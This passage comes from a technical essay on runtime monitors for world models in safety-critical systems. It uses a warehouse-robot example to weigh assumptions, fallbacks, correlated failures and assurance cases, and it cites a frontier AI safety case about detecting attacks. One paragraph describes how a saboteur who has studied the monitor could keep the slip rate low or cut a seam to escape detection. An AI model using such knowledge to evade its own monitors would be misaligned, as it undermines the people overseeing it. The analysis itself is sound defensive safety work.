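The designs also differ in how much of the system around the monitor they cover.

| Design | Sensor errors | After an alarm | What detection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsch and Platzer | must stay within a known limit | fallback proven safe if the modelled physics holds again | the readings contradict the model before the harm |
| Ruchkin and colleagues | partly covered by the monitored assumptions | no tested fallback | failures resemble those in the calibration data |
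| Kurečka and colleagues | the model has to predict the readings, errors included | no tested fallback | the features reveal the error, and the bets can profit from it |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | the monitor has to see the true state | fallback left to future work | the violation is large and lasts long enough |

An engineer could run an exact check and a betting monitor side by side, though the two would still share their sensors.

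Only Ruchkin and colleagues compared their monitors' outputs with whether the system later failed. In the other statistical tests, researchers introduced a change and counted the alarms that followed. Those detection rates depend on which changes the researchers chose, so an engineer cannot use them to estimate how often a real building, vehicle or robot would go wrong in a way that its monitor could detect in time.

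## Is the assumption that remains better than the one it replaced?

All the monitors in the last section depended on some claim about how their models could be wrong. Critics who say that a monitor *merely* moves the assumption imply that the designer gains nothing by the move. Four questions help to check this: whether the new assumption is logically weaker than the old one, whether it is explicit, whether engineers can gather evidence for it without relying on the world model, and whether the consequences are milder if it is false.

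### Applying the four tests

Assuming that the world lies in the model set M or among the covered alternatives C is logically weaker than assuming that it lies in M, so the new assumption is at least as probable as the old one. An engineer who gives the model a 95% chance of being right and a covered error a 4% chance is 95% confident in the old assumption and 99% confident in the new one. This comparison no longer holds if the designer shrinks M after installing the monitor, as the car maker did when it replaced a wet-road model with a rain detector. The gain also disappears if the fallback is safe only in worlds inside M.

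Ammann's point that the assumptions are at least explicit is true of only some monitors. Anyone can work out which errors a slip counter tuned to 3% will detect. A threshold on a neural network's anomaly score also detects some errors better than others, but usually nobody has written down which. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose giving each component a contract that lists the conditions it relies on, such as sensor quality and weather, and having it report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Separate teams may still write down different assumptions. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that monitors and safety cases may encode different views of uncertainty or acceptable risk. For example, a car's monitor might accept 50 metres of visibility when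 its safety proof requires 100.

Whether engineers can gather separate evidence depends on the hazard. Suppose the warehouse designer assumes that, whatever film the supplier uses, at most one slip in 3,000 injures someone. At a 3% slip rate, that is one injury in 100,000 lifts. If boxes fall only when the gripper slips, engineers can use a test rig to provoke slips over an empty floor. About 9,000 slips without a fall would support the assumed ratio for that film with 95% confidence. This would take 150 hours at one slip a minute, while a working robot would need 300,000 lifts to slip that many times. Engineers also change the film deliberately on the rig. Zou stresses that safety arguments often require this kind of causal knowledge, because a record of what usually happens together does not show what would happen if conditions changed.

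The harm a false assumption does depends on how it is false. If one slip in 300 injures someone instead of one in 3,000, the chance of an injury before the alarm rises in proportion, from about 0.5% to about 5%. But if a seam can give way without any slips beforehand, that chance rises to at least 99.9%.

### Worn pads, split seams and saboteurs

Worn gripper pads pass all four tests. Suppose new pads slip on 1% of lifts, wear adds one percentage point every 1,000 lifts, and boxes start to fall only when the slip rate reaches 10%, after 9,000 lifts. A monitor betting on a 3% rate, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, loses a little wealth at first. Its average log wealth reaches the alarm level after about 2,200 lifts, when the slip rate is about 3.2%, leaving about 6,800 lifts to change the pads. The designer has kept the old model, can state the added assumption in one sentence, and can ask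 the manufacturer for wear tests. If boxes start to fall at a slip rate of 5% instead, the alarm still comes about 1,800 lifts before they do.

The assumption that seams never split without earlier slips does badly on the most important criteria. The designer can write it down, but only tests of the film itself can support it. If it is false, the injury is as sudden as it would have been without a monitor.

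A saboteur is harder still to rule out. Someone who knows that the monitor bets on a 3% slip rate can hold the rate at 1.5%, which gives the monitor less than a one in ten chance of ever raising an alarm. They can also leave the slip rate alone and cut a seam. Film tests and accident records are poor evidence about what someone who has studied the monitor will do. The average miss rate over likely errors is also irrelevant, because a saboteur will choose the error the monitor is most likely to miss.

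### How a monitor can make matters worse

A monitor can increase the total risk if its owner relaxes other precautions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, split equally between drifts, of which the monitor catches 99%, and late deviations, which it almost never catches. A wrong model injures someone unless the monitor raises an alarm first or a fence prevents the injury, as it does nine times in ten. With the fence and no monitor, the risk of injury is 0.5%. If the owner installs the monitor and removes the fence, the risk rises to about 2.5%.

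Months without an alarm make a drift very unlikely, but they do not justify removing the fence, because the chance of a late deviation still to come stays at about 2.6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) goes further and shows that if successive runs of a program may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor must eventually become less confident as successful runs accumulate. This is because a very long clean record fits unreliable software whose runs all succeed or fail together.

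The fallback can also depend on the same wrong model. Suppose it tightens the grip and lowers the box, and with the old film this injures someone at most once in 1,000 alarms. The new film splits under pressure, which raises the rate to one in five. If normal lifting with the new film injures someone once in 100,000 lifts, the risk of an injury over 10,000 lifts is about 9.5% without a monitor. With the monitor, an alarm is almost certain over those lifts, and the risk is about 20%.

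In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that a guard that checks a self-driving car's proposed actions by simulating them on the car's own world model is only as good as that model. Automatic emergency braking avoids this dependence by using a simple sensor, such as radar, and its own model of vehicle dynamics. Engineers can be very sure of it within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, but it can brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system that uses a different model from the main controller's and sits between that controller and the emergency brake. If the main system takes an object for a cardboard box, the safety system might treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes early.

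They concede that it is hard to show how much a different design helps in a particular case. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give one reason in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Even if separate teams write two versions of a program, some inputs are difficult for both. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together on one input in a million. But if all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails a tenth of the time, both fail on one input in 10,000. Heavy rain at night could be difficult for both a monitor and its fallback.

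### Can a second monitor check the first one's assumption?

Adding a second monitor to check the first one's assumption about precursors, and a third to check the second, does not get around the proof about late deviations. Together they amount to one monitor that raises an alarm whenever any of them does, with a false-alarm rate of at most the sum of theirs. The proof covers every such rule, so if the rates add up to 0.1%, the whole set still misses a late deviation at least 99.9% of the time. Splitting the 0.1% equally between two monitors also raises the first one's average time to detect a 3% slip rate from about 525 lifts to about 578.

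A second monitor is still useful if it has new information, such as images from a camera that watches the seams.

A second check can also find faults in the first monitor. For example, the robot could occasionally simulate a slip to see whether the counter registers it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through a similar case with invented figures. A faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle, which judges whether each result is correct, is unreliable. If engineers first require strong evidence that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13%.

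Across a fleet, a second monitor can check the assumed ratio of slips to injuries. Suppose the assumed ratio is 3,000 slips per injury, but the true ratio is 30. A monitor that bets on the true ratio, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, needs about 57 slips on average to raise an alarm. Each robot's own monitor stops it after about 16 slips, so reaching 57 takes about four robots, and about two people are injured before the alarm. The alarm comes too late for them, but it protects workers in the other warehouses.

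### What engineers do when no test can settle the matter

Safety engineers have long dealt with assumptions that no feasible test can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is the requirement that catastrophic failures in civil airliners happen less than once in a billion flying hours. The requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

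They calculated what a clean record shows to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So there is a 50% chance that the system will keep running without failure for as long as it already has. Someone who wants the median time to failure to be a billion hours needs a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a warehouse owner who wants to be 99% sure of the next million lifts needs 99 million lifts without a failure.

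A good record with earlier products adds little confidence in a new one. If a team has chosen the covered alternatives for ten monitors and all ten choices proved sound, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh choice an expected 11/12 (92%) chance of being sound, assuming the new case resembles the old ones.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software. The standard also warns that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

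A strong prior belief can fill the gap, but then the claim depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe in that median from the start. In mechanical engineering, such beliefs often come from safety margins, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks this continuity, because its failures come from unusual combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress. An assumption about precursors amounts to a claim that a particular hazard has this continuity, which is true of worn pads but not of sabotage or a seam that splits without warning.

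Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about twenty years after their original paper. They denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then mattered more. They also complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such figures would help designers of world models judge how often their assumptions fail. They wrote that if the available evidence cannot show that a requirement is met, the options are to deploy with limited confidence, not to deploy, or to set a less strict requirement as an open political decision about acceptable risk.

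Engineers often organise the remaining doubts in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, advocate making each step of the argument deductive, even if this requires more evidence. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, accepts that full knowledge would take omniscience, so he asks engineers for a belief so well justified that they are sure they have dealt with every doubt and objection.

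In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording conditions such as the accuracy of a model, or the independence of two components, as separate claims. These conditions are often the main source of the doubts that remain. Engineers then grade each remaining doubt by its likelihood and its worst consequence:

- a significant doubt needs a remedy;
- a minor doubt is tolerable alone, but many of them together might not be;
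- a group of minor doubts is manageable if its size and total severity stay below the threshold for concern;
- a doubt is negligible if even many similar ones together would not matter.

Only manageable or negligible doubts may remain at the end. Engineers can accept the possibility of a late deviation that could kill someone only if they can show that it is very unlikely, and the absence of an alarm from a monitor cannot show this.

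In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues analysed part of an argument that an AI system would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To be 95% confident in an argument with only seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. Another claim was that the company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They were 48% confident that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, 81% confident that staff would then update the safety case within five days, and 56% confident that the system would go offline within one more day. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each figure as conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the overall confidence is the product, about 22%.

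A monitored world model has the same structure, because the alarm, the handover and the fallback must all work. If the alarm is 99% reliable but the fallback is safe only 80% of the time, the chance that both succeed is at most 80%.

### What a complete guarantee would say

For the warehouse robot, the guarantee could read as follows.

| Part of the guarantee | Statement |
|---|---|
| Horizon | One delivery of film, used for 10,000 lifts. The monitor restarts with each delivery. |
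| Model set M | Whatever happened earlier, each lift has at most a 1% chance of a slip. The rest of the warehouse matches the safety proof, which limits the risk of injury to 0.01% per delivery. |
| Covered alternatives C | Whatever happened earlier, each lift in the delivery has at least a 3% chance of a slip. |
| Precursors and harm | In C, the chance of an injury on any lift is at most 1/3,000 of the chance of a slip. |
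| Monitor | It bets on a 3% slip rate and has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. |
| Fallback | The arm lowers the box inside a fence and stops. In M and C, the risk of injury after an alarm is at most 0.1%, and tests on a rig support this figure without using the world model. |
| Bound if the world is in M | About 0.01% |
| Bound if the world is in C | About 0.71% |
| Bound in any other world | None |

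The 0.71% is the sum of a miss rate of at most 0.61% and the fallback's 0.1%. At a 3% slip rate, the monitor raises an alarm after at most about 608 lifts on average, including the overshoot, or about 18 slips. With one injury per 3,000 slips, the chance of an injury before the alarm is at most 0.61%. At higher slip rates the alarm comes after fewer slips, so the bound still holds. Without the monitor, a full delivery at a 3% slip rate carries an injury risk of about 9.5%.

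The designer should also state how likely each row is to apply. Suppose a delivery has a 95% chance of being in M, a 4.5% chance of being in C at a 3% slip rate, and a 0.5% chance of being in neither, in which case an injury is certain. The monitor then reduces the risk from about 0.94% to about 0.54%. Worlds that the guarantee does not cover account for 0.5 percentage points of the remaining risk. The owner could reduce this part by testing the seams of each new film or keeping the fence.
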